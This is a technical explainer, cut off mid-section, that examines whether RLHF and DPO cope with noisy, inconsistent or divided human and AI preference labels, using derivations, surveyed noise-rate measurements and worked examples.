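# Are RLHF and DPO robust to noisy, inconsistent preference data?

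## What do RLHF and DPO do with preference data, and what is being claimed about them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Both come late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer that people rate more highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known products of RLHF. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

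RLHF and DPO both learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected by an annotator, who may be a person or an AI judge. For example, the prompt might ask for a summary of a forum post about a quarrel between flatmates. Summary A gives the cause of the quarrel and summary B leaves it out. The annotator picks A. In its basic form, the record contains the prompt, A as chosen and B as rejected, but not how sure the annotator was or whether another annotator would have picked B.

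Preference data contains mistakes, near-ties and real differences of opinion. Some people claim that RLHF is unsuitable for such noisy, inconsistent data and that DPO is robust to it. To judge this claim, we need to know what each method does with each preference pair.

### One pair in RLHF

RLHF first turns choices into scores. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise that dates from 1952:

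$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance.

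The model therefore allows for some inconsistency. If 70 of 100 annotators would choose summary A, its lead is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The lead is the same whether the other 30 misread the post or wanted a different sort of summary, so the formula cannot distinguish an error from a difference in values.

The scores come from a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer has given way to one that outputs a single number. Its training minimizes the loss

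$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the dataset, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser) and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs. If the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the pair contributes −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. Training widens A's lead and so shrinks that number.

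After this the pair has done its work. In the second stage the policy, which is the language model in training, writes fresh answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in most studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

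with $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two agree. Beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores for very different ones may mean little. The annotator's preference for A over B thus reaches the policy indirectly, through scores for texts that no annotator has read.

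### From the RLHF objective to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on the fact that this objective has an exact solution on paper. For any single prompt, and for any reward $r$, the quantity to maximize equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

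where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy has no influence on the first term, and a KL divergence cannot fall below zero. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself: the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every text the model could write, which is hopeless. But the equation for $\pi^*$ also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

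$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and looking for the parameters $\theta$ that make the annotators' choices most probable, yields the DPO loss:

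$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, the score that DPO assigns to an answer. In the flatmates example, with beta at 0.1, suppose the log-probability of summary A has risen from −45 under the reference model to −42 under the policy, while that of B has fallen from −48 to −50. The implicit rewards are then 0.3 and −0.2, the lead is 0.5, the probability of the annotator's choice is 0.62 and the pair's loss is about 0.47. The next training step raises A's log-probability relative to B's in the policy itself. DPO uses no separate scorer, and the policy generates no new answers during training.

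The two loss functions are the same function applied to different scores, and neither has a term for the chance that a label is wrong. Lambert calls it a common misunderstanding that DPO does without a reward model, since it is "learning a reward model at its core". Apart from tuning, any difference in how the methods cope with bad labels would have to come from either the kind of network that represents the scores or RLHF's extra stage of generating and scoring new answers. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues similarly argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that scores for single answers can stand in for preferences between pairs, and the second is that a reward model will generalize to answers the policy produces later. DPO avoids only the second. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C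 and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, so DPO has the same problem as RLHF.

RLHF and DPO share an objective but can produce different results. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two methods reach equally good policies given unlimited data, perfect optimization, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a policy model that can represent the best policy. These conditions seldom hold in practice. The paper's example is an OpenAI project that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

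### Dividing the claim

The statement "RLHF is unsuitable for noisy preference data and DPO is robust to it" combines three claims, one about RLHF, one about DPO and one about cause. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim that RLHF fails on inconsistent data means that RLHF produces worse models when the labels are less consistent. Testing it requires training one model with RLHF on good labels and another on worse ones, then measuring how much worse the second model is. Poor results from RLHF on one dataset do not settle the question. The strongest version of the claim, that RLHF cannot work with inconsistent data at all, is already hard to defend, because companies have built successful assistants with RLHF on labels from fallible people.

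Showing that DPO does not fail requires the same measurement for DPO. Showing that the choice of method makes the difference requires training both methods from the same starting model, on the same pairs, with comparable tuning. The comparison also has to measure how quickly model quality falls as the labels get worse, because one method could produce the better model at every level of label quality and still lose quality faster. That method would be stronger but less robust.

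"Noisy" and "inconsistent" also cover three different problems. Random noise makes every pair equally likely to be mislabeled. Systematic errors follow a pattern, such as favoring longer answers. Disagreement means that annotators label the same pair differently, and each may be right by their own standards. Success with random noise is little evidence of success with the other two. With disagreement, there may be no correct label to recover, so it is unclear at the outset what success would mean.

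The research literature gives little support to the general claim, and some of it asserts the opposite. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as prone to overfitting on noisy datasets because it "lacks the smoothing effect provided by a separately trained reward model", and calls this the main barrier to replacing PPO where data is plentiful and noisy. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, accept that inconsistent annotation often compromises RLHF, but they also criticize DPO because it typically treats pairs that divided the annotators the same as pairs on which they all agreed. The nearest published basis for calling DPO robust is *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), but it addresses robustness to low-quality answers in the data, which is a different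 problem from swapped chosen and rejected answers.

### Training stability and robustness

DPO has a solid reputation for stable training, which is close to robustness. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as "generally known to be more stable and easier to train than PPO", and Shi and colleagues attribute this stability to DPO being a form of supervised learning on a fixed dataset. PPO has to coordinate several networks while the policy changes, which also changes the data it learns from, and a badly chosen setting can ruin a training run.

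Training stability is how reliably a run succeeds across random seeds and settings, whatever the quality of the labels. Robustness is how little the trained model worsens as the labels get worse. A method can be stable without being robust, since ten runs that all finish smoothly and agree with one another may have learned the same wrong labels. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes DPO's formulation as more stable but states that its loss "is not robust to label noise in the dataset".

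Other papers use "robustness" for both. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) labels a table as a robustness comparison between DPO and PPO. The experiment compared models trained with three random seeds, measuring how closely the resulting weight changes aligned, with 1 meaning the same direction. For the combined helpfulness vector (the difference between training towards helpfulness and training away from it), DPO scored 0.999 and PPO 0.257. These scores measure consistency between seeds. The paper suggests sensitivity to "reward noise" as a likely reason for PPO's variation, but comparing seeds cannot show whether bad labels contributed.

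The two properties can affect each other, which gives the claim some support. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), researchers ran PPO without the KL penalty against several reward models. PPO was more stable with reward models whose training had suppressed incorrect and ambiguous preferences. The policy moved away from its starting point at a steady pace, and its fluency did not swing violently. Bad labels can therefore contribute to unstable PPO runs, a problem DPO avoids because it has no PPO stage. However, this result does not show how much the same labels would harm a policy that learns from them directly, as it does in DPO.

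### What the original DPO paper tested

People sometimes cite Rafailov and colleagues for this claim, who call RLHF "complex and often unstable" and DPO stable. Both remarks concern the training procedure. Their analysis of the instability, which does not involve wrong labels, looks at PPO-style algorithms and identifies the normalizing term of the RLHF objective as a cause. If an algorithm estimates this term poorly, its updates vary wildly.

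The word "robust" here refers to performance across sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a trained model chooses each next word. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time at temperature zero. PPO's best result, also at temperature zero, was about 57%. As the temperature rose, DPO held up much better, while PPO's performance could fall to that of the untuned base model. This result is useful to anyone deploying a model, but it doesn't test robustness to noisy preference data, because temperature is applied after training and the training labels were the same at every temperature.

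Rafailov and colleagues did not test how label noise affects DPO. In their first experiment, on steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, the same automatic classifier labelled the data and measured success, so the labels were clean by construction. The summarization and dialogue experiments used real human preferences, which certainly included some mistakes, but they did not vary the share of mistakes or compare the results with training on cleaned data. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) cite the paper as having shown robustness to noise "in some scenarios", which is fair if it means only that DPO produced good models from imperfect human labels. They say the same of RLHF in that sentence, citing OpenAI's work from 2022, and report in the next that DPO's performance drops significantly when the noise rate is high.

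This distinction is easily lost in retelling. *ROPO* (2024), a paper about noisy preferences, cites Rafailov and colleagues for RLHF's unstable training in real-world applications. The citation sits next to a discussion of bad labels, so a reader could mistake the instability for an effect of those labels. A post on the Alignment Forum, *direct preference optimization in one minute*, quotes the temperature result and adds that DPO "removes the possibility that the reward model underfits". A model underfits when it is too weak to capture the pattern in its data. Wrong labels often create the opposite danger, since a model strong enough to fit every pair will also fit the mistakes.

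### Two uses of the name RLHF

Loose use of the term "RLHF" makes all of this harder to check. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes classic RLHF as collecting preference pairs, training a reward model and optimizing the policy against it, and DPO as combining the last two steps. In that description, DPO is a shortcut within RLHF, and some researchers use "RLHF" for both methods. Shi and colleagues note this in a footnote and reserve the term for the two-stage method. The claim contrasts RLHF with DPO, so it makes sense only if "RLHF" excludes DPO, as it does from here on.

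The wider usage of "RLHF" can lead readers to misinterpret evidence. In the subtitle of *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues describe their robust loss as being "for RLHF", but their algorithm is a modified DPO designed to handle pairs with reversed labels. Someone who knew only the title could take the paper as proof that RLHF needs repair, when the paper is about repairing DPO.

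## How noisy and inconsistent are real preference data?

Published estimates of the share of noisy preference pairs range from roughly 20% to 40%. These figures include mistaken labels as well as near-ties, differences of taste and errors in whatever the researchers compared the labels with.

### Kinds of unreliable label

In the simplest kind of noise, an annotator misreads the conversation or marks the wrong answer. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports clear cases in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of conversations with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one, the user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen answer proposes board games again, and the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

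Labels on near-ties are harder to call mistakes. Anthropic-HH contains pairs in which both answers give usable advice on killing birds or cheating in exams, and the annotator still had to pick one. The choice may depend on a trivial detail, and another annotator could easily choose the other answer. Some annotation forms do not let annotators record a tie. Lambert describes an early Anthropic scale with eight levels of preference and no midpoint. Training then used only which answer the annotator preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

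Systematic errors push many labels in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. Reward models can learn such errors. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, they often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, largely because annotators lack knowledge or time or have cognitive biases. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the causes of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

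Many conflicting labels involve no error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was the better response to a user asking if a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) calls this kind of disagreement human label variation and reserves "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. Better guidelines can reduce errors but cannot remove differences of taste. These differences are not visible in most large public preference datasets, which either use one annotator per pair or combine several annotators' labels into one.

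Disagreement between annotators can also produce cycles. Suppose three annotators compare three summaries of the flatmates' quarrel. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority labels form a cycle. The data collection method can hide such cycles. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at once, and one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle.

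### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator may also judge the same pair of answers differently on another day. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer 68% of the time, with 74% agreement when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Differences between people cannot explain these reversals, since each person was compared only with themselves.

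Preferences also depend on whether annotators score each answer separately or rank the two side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that these two methods gave conflicting results in up to 60% of comparisons. Ties account for part of this disagreement, since GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied most of the labels, gave both answers the same score in 57% of pairs. When the scores differed, the ranking favored the higher-scored answer more often than not.

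*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should establish whether labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. It draws on sixty years of behavioral science. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. In later experiments, some people chose A over B but rated B higher, and some reacted differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate".

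The paper sorts labels into four categories:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference forms on the spot, from whatever consideration is most prominent at that moment.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the procedure, such as an annotator who did not read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled.

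Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, fix faulty procedures, and train on genuine preferences, including conflicting ones. Repeating questions helps to tell these categories apart, but it doesn't reveal when an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the researchers meant something else, because that annotator's answers will still be consistent.

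Their evidence comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people score texts on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared the scores that the same annotator gave to near-identical items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 PRISM pairs and 36% of 673 PluriHarms pairs. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. It rises to 55% in an appendix check of almost 44,000 similar pairs.

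They then classified 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. The classifications depend on the researchers' own reading of the content, including their view that nobody is likely to hold a stable preference about a greeting.

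In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, wording had large effects. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. For prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though this result comes from only three pairs.

In a separate analysis of PluriHarms, the researchers measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the less consistent, high-ratio annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts, which is the paper's best-known figure. If inconsistency were purely random,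 it should not have made ratings more lenient. Adding more annotators of the same kind would therefore not remove its effect.

The ratio is only a rough measure of self-contradiction. Two prompts about self-harm can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and an annotator who recognizes this will rate them differently. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers drew only on the more consistent half of annotators and for 11 when they drew only on the less consistent half, so some changes may come from using a different panel.

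PluriHarms contains ratings of single prompts, so 18.6% is not a flip rate for preference pairs. Someone whose ratings drift by 20 points may still prefer the same answer in a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

### Errors by AI judges

AI judges are also inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reran the same comparisons with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each changed its verdict in about 14% of reruns on average. Both models gave the same verdict every time on more than a quarter of the 29 questions, but their verdicts were close to random on the least stable ones. GPT-4o-mini also favored the answer shown first.

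The order of the answers still affects newer models' judgments. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of research proposals twice, once in each order. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same proposal both times in at least 89% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80%. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 72–76%.

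Researchers can detect this kind of error by swapping the answers and asking again. Errors that a judge makes consistently are harder to find. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) used AI to score how much earlier papers had contributed to new ones. It found the AI's scores more repeatable than people's, but warns that the AI may be repeating the same bias. Using several judges only partly protects against this. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with one another on 84–91% of criteria for grading health answers, but the paper cautions that they may share biases.

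### Measured rates

The usual source for the 20–40% range is Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, for example the preference of a domain expert, and collect these rates from earlier papers:

| Source of the labels | Data | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
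| People | MT-Bench (test questions for chatbots) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public website) | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Anthropic-HH | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
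| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions using web search) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

The rates are not fully comparable. For instance, the table lists disagreements between a reward model and a dataset of human choices as the reward model's errors, but the human label may be wrong.

Yeh and colleagues used eight high-scoring public reward models to check the human labels in Anthropic-HH. For 7% of the labels, none of the models agreed with the human choice, and for another 19%, only one to three did. Over a quarter of the labels therefore conflicted with most of the models. This share was 39% in the harmlessness data and 21% in the helpfulness data.

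Most of these conflicts are probably not labeling mistakes. Three people relabeled 160 of the pairs, this time with the option of calling both answers good or both bad. Where no reward model had supported the original label and the new annotators also rejected it, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabeling. Even if that share held for every label that no reward model supported, these mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset, though the remaining labels may contain others. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, differences in taste, criteria or thresholds explained 94% of cases and mislabeling only 2%.

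DPO datasets have similar problems. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open DPO datasets against a separate reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. A second reward model gave broadly similar results. Many HelpSteer pairs received almost equal scores, which suggests near-ties cause some of the disagreement. The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot.

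Researchers can measure disagreement directly in datasets with several annotators per pair. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They left out pairs where annotators reported only ties or slight preferences. In samples they examined by hand, the length and detail of the answers contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. HelpSteer2's original public release omitted the pairs with the most disagreement, so it looked more consistent than the full set of collected labels.

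### From agreement to error

OpenAI reported that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two labelers can disagree when only one of them has made a mistake, so this figure does not mean that 27% of the labels were wrong.

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is

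$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

if annotators are right more often than wrong. With $a = 0.73$, the square root is about 0.68 and $e$ is about 16%. A second group of InstructGPT labelers, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 13%.

This calculation fails if there is no single right answer. If 84% of people prefer detailed summaries, 16% prefer short ones, and everyone labels according to their own taste, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The formula then gives a 16% error rate, even though nobody made an error.

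It also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose instead that all annotators get the same 46% of pairs right and toss a coin on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, but the true error rate is 27% if the difficult pairs have right answers and zero if they are exact ties.

Shared errors are more dangerous because they raise the error rate without changing how often annotators agree. Suppose annotators have the usual 16% error rate on most pairs, but on one pair in five a confidently stated falsehood misleads them, and they choose the wrong answer 84% of the time. The overall error rate rises to about 30%, but two annotators still agree on 73% of pairs of either kind.

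How a study treats ties can change its agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two human annotators gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons when ties were allowed. They chose opposite winners on only 10%, so in most of their disagreements, one saw a tie where the other saw a winner. If they had been forced to pick a winner, some of these disagreements would have become agreements and others would have become opposite choices.

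### What a "noise rate" is measured against

Agreement alone cannot identify errors, so researchers often compare labels with an outside standard. The meaning of the resulting noise rate depends on that standard.

Comparing annotators' labels with experts' labels comes closest to measuring error when the question has an answer that experts know. This works well for a mathematical proof or a claim about medicine. But it measures only a difference in taste when the choice is between a long and a short answer about necklaces.

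Comparing labels with reward models' judgments measures how often the labels conflict with what those models have learned, including their biases. The result also depends on the rule for calling a label wrong. In Yeh and colleagues' data, the noise rate is 7% if all eight reward models must disagree with the label and 26% if more than half must. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, describes another approach, in which reward models are trained on the dataset itself. The pairs where the chosen answer scores lowest relative to the rejected one are then treated as mislabeled. The researcher decides in advance what percentage of pairs to count as wrong, so this approach doesn't estimate the noise rate.

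Comparing annotators with the majority vote measures how often individuals disagree with the group. If three annotators each have an independent 16% chance of error, each will be outvoted by the other two about 13% of the time, and the majority will be wrong on about 7% of pairs. On pairs where a confidently stated falsehood raises each annotator's chance of error to 84%, each is still outvoted about 13% of the time, but the majority is wrong on about 93% of pairs. The comparison then counts the few annotators who noticed the falsehood as noise, just as it does anyone with a minority preference on a matter of taste.

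## What does a wrong label do inside each method?

RLHF and DPO fit the same loss to the same labels, so with unlimited data and flexible enough models, wrong labels move both equally far from the right policy. In practice, wrong labels affect the two methods differently because data is limited and the finished model writes answers that no annotator has judged.

### One optimum, noise included

Suppose that 90% of careful annotators would choose summary A of the flatmates' quarrel, and that a faulty interface swaps one label in five at random. A recorded vote for A is then either a real vote for A that came through intact or a vote for B that the interface swapped. If $P$ is the true preference and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate, the observed preference is

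$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = 0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.74$$

*ROPO* proves that DPO's best-fitting policy reproduces this observed preference instead of the true one, and concludes that DPO does not tolerate noise. The same proof works for a reward model, because a logistic loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share of votes in the data, whichever network supplies the scores. The true gap between the two scores is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, but both methods learn a gap of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

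The best policy under either method multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With clean labels, the odds on A are $e^{2.20/0.5}$, or about 81 to 1, so the policy writes A 98.8% of the time. With the noisy labels, the odds drop to about 8 to 1 and A's share falls to 89.0%, so users would see B, the worse summary, about nine times as often.

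Beta affects how visible the damage is. At beta 1, the noise lowers A's share from 90% to 74%. At beta 0.1, A's share stays above 99.99% with or without the noise, because the policy almost always writes the higher-scoring answer, even when its lead is small.

RLHF and DPO reach the same result even when label noise makes the preferences inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a third summary, C, loses to B as often as B loses to A. With clean labels, the score gaps are 2.20 from A to B, 2.20 from B to C and 4.39 from A to C. With a flip rate of 0.2, they become 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no three scores can produce those gaps. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit is 0.82 between neighbors and 1.64 between A and C. Both methods would arrive at this fit, because Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share an optimum whether or not the preferences follow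 Bradley–Terry, provided that the loss has a finite minimum.

### Shrinking a gap and reversing it

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for random flips gives

$$\tilde P - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive and the majority preference doesn't change. The gap shrinks, but A still outscores B. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward that ranks answers correctly is enough for the policy to improve on the reference model, both in RLHF and in methods like DPO that learn from a fixed dataset. Improving on the reference model is a low bar, though. In the example, noisy training raises A from 50% to 89%, still well short of 98.8%.

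Random flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a pair with a 60% preference keeps about three-fifths of its gap, while a pair with a 99% preference keeps less than a third. The gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however obvious the better answer is. Much of the loss is therefore in the model's ability to distinguish a slightly clumsy answer from a terrible one.

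*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models noise that falls mainly on near-ties by multiplying every true gap by a factor $\alpha$ before the annotator chooses, so close pairs become almost random while clear ones are affected less. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the learned gap for A and B is 1.10 instead of 2.20. Halving beta would restore the clean policy exactly, since only the ratio of score to beta matters. No single change of beta can do this for random flips, because they shrink different gaps by different proportions.

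Systematic labeling errors can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose B is long and confident, and annotators who skim it mislabel 60% of such pairs. The observed preference for A is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.42. The gap becomes −0.32, and at beta 0.5 the policy writes A only 34% of the time, less often than the reference model did. If one pair in ten is like this and the rest are clean, the flip rate across the dataset is 6%. On the affected prompts, that dataset does more harm than one with 20% random flips.

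### When a pair has only one label

These calculations assume enough labels to reveal what share of annotators prefer each answer, but many preference datasets record only one label per pair. The loss on one label, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, in favor of whichever answer was labeled better.

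A single dissenting vote changes this. If five annotators split four to one, the loss is

$$-4\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap. It is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.8, which puts the gap at log 4, or 1.39. The dissent has this effect even if the dissenter misread the answers.

For DPO, an infinite gap means the losing answer's probability goes to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens at every value of beta, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. A handful of labels can easily be unanimous even when the true preference is only 80%. They tested DPO on three answers, with each pair compared once and one answer winning both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, the policy had converged on the winner at every beta they tried. They also found that an answer with no wins ends up with zero probability. A good answer would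 therefore be eliminated if it lost its only comparison through a labeling mistake.

Reward models have the same weakness. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with another three-answer example. The first answer has a true reward of 1 and the others 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under Bradley–Terry, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting reward model scores it infinitely higher than the first, despite the 1,000 other comparisons, and a policy that optimizes the score without constraint converges on it. This can happen without annotator error, but a 20% flip rate would raise the risk from 27% to 36%.

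Real training stops long before any gap becomes infinite, and a network cannot adjust each pair independently of the others. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that these limits help RLHF more than DPO. They observe that, in practice, reward models underfit labels that look unanimous, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This is a plausible reason to expect RLHF to cope better with one-off errors, but their experiments compare DPO with their own altered loss, not with RLHF.

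### How hard each label pushes

The gradient shows how strongly a pair changes the model at each training step. Let $\Delta$ now stand for the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one under the current scores. The slope of −log σ(Δ) is −σ(−Δ), and the chain rule then gives one pair's contribution in each method:

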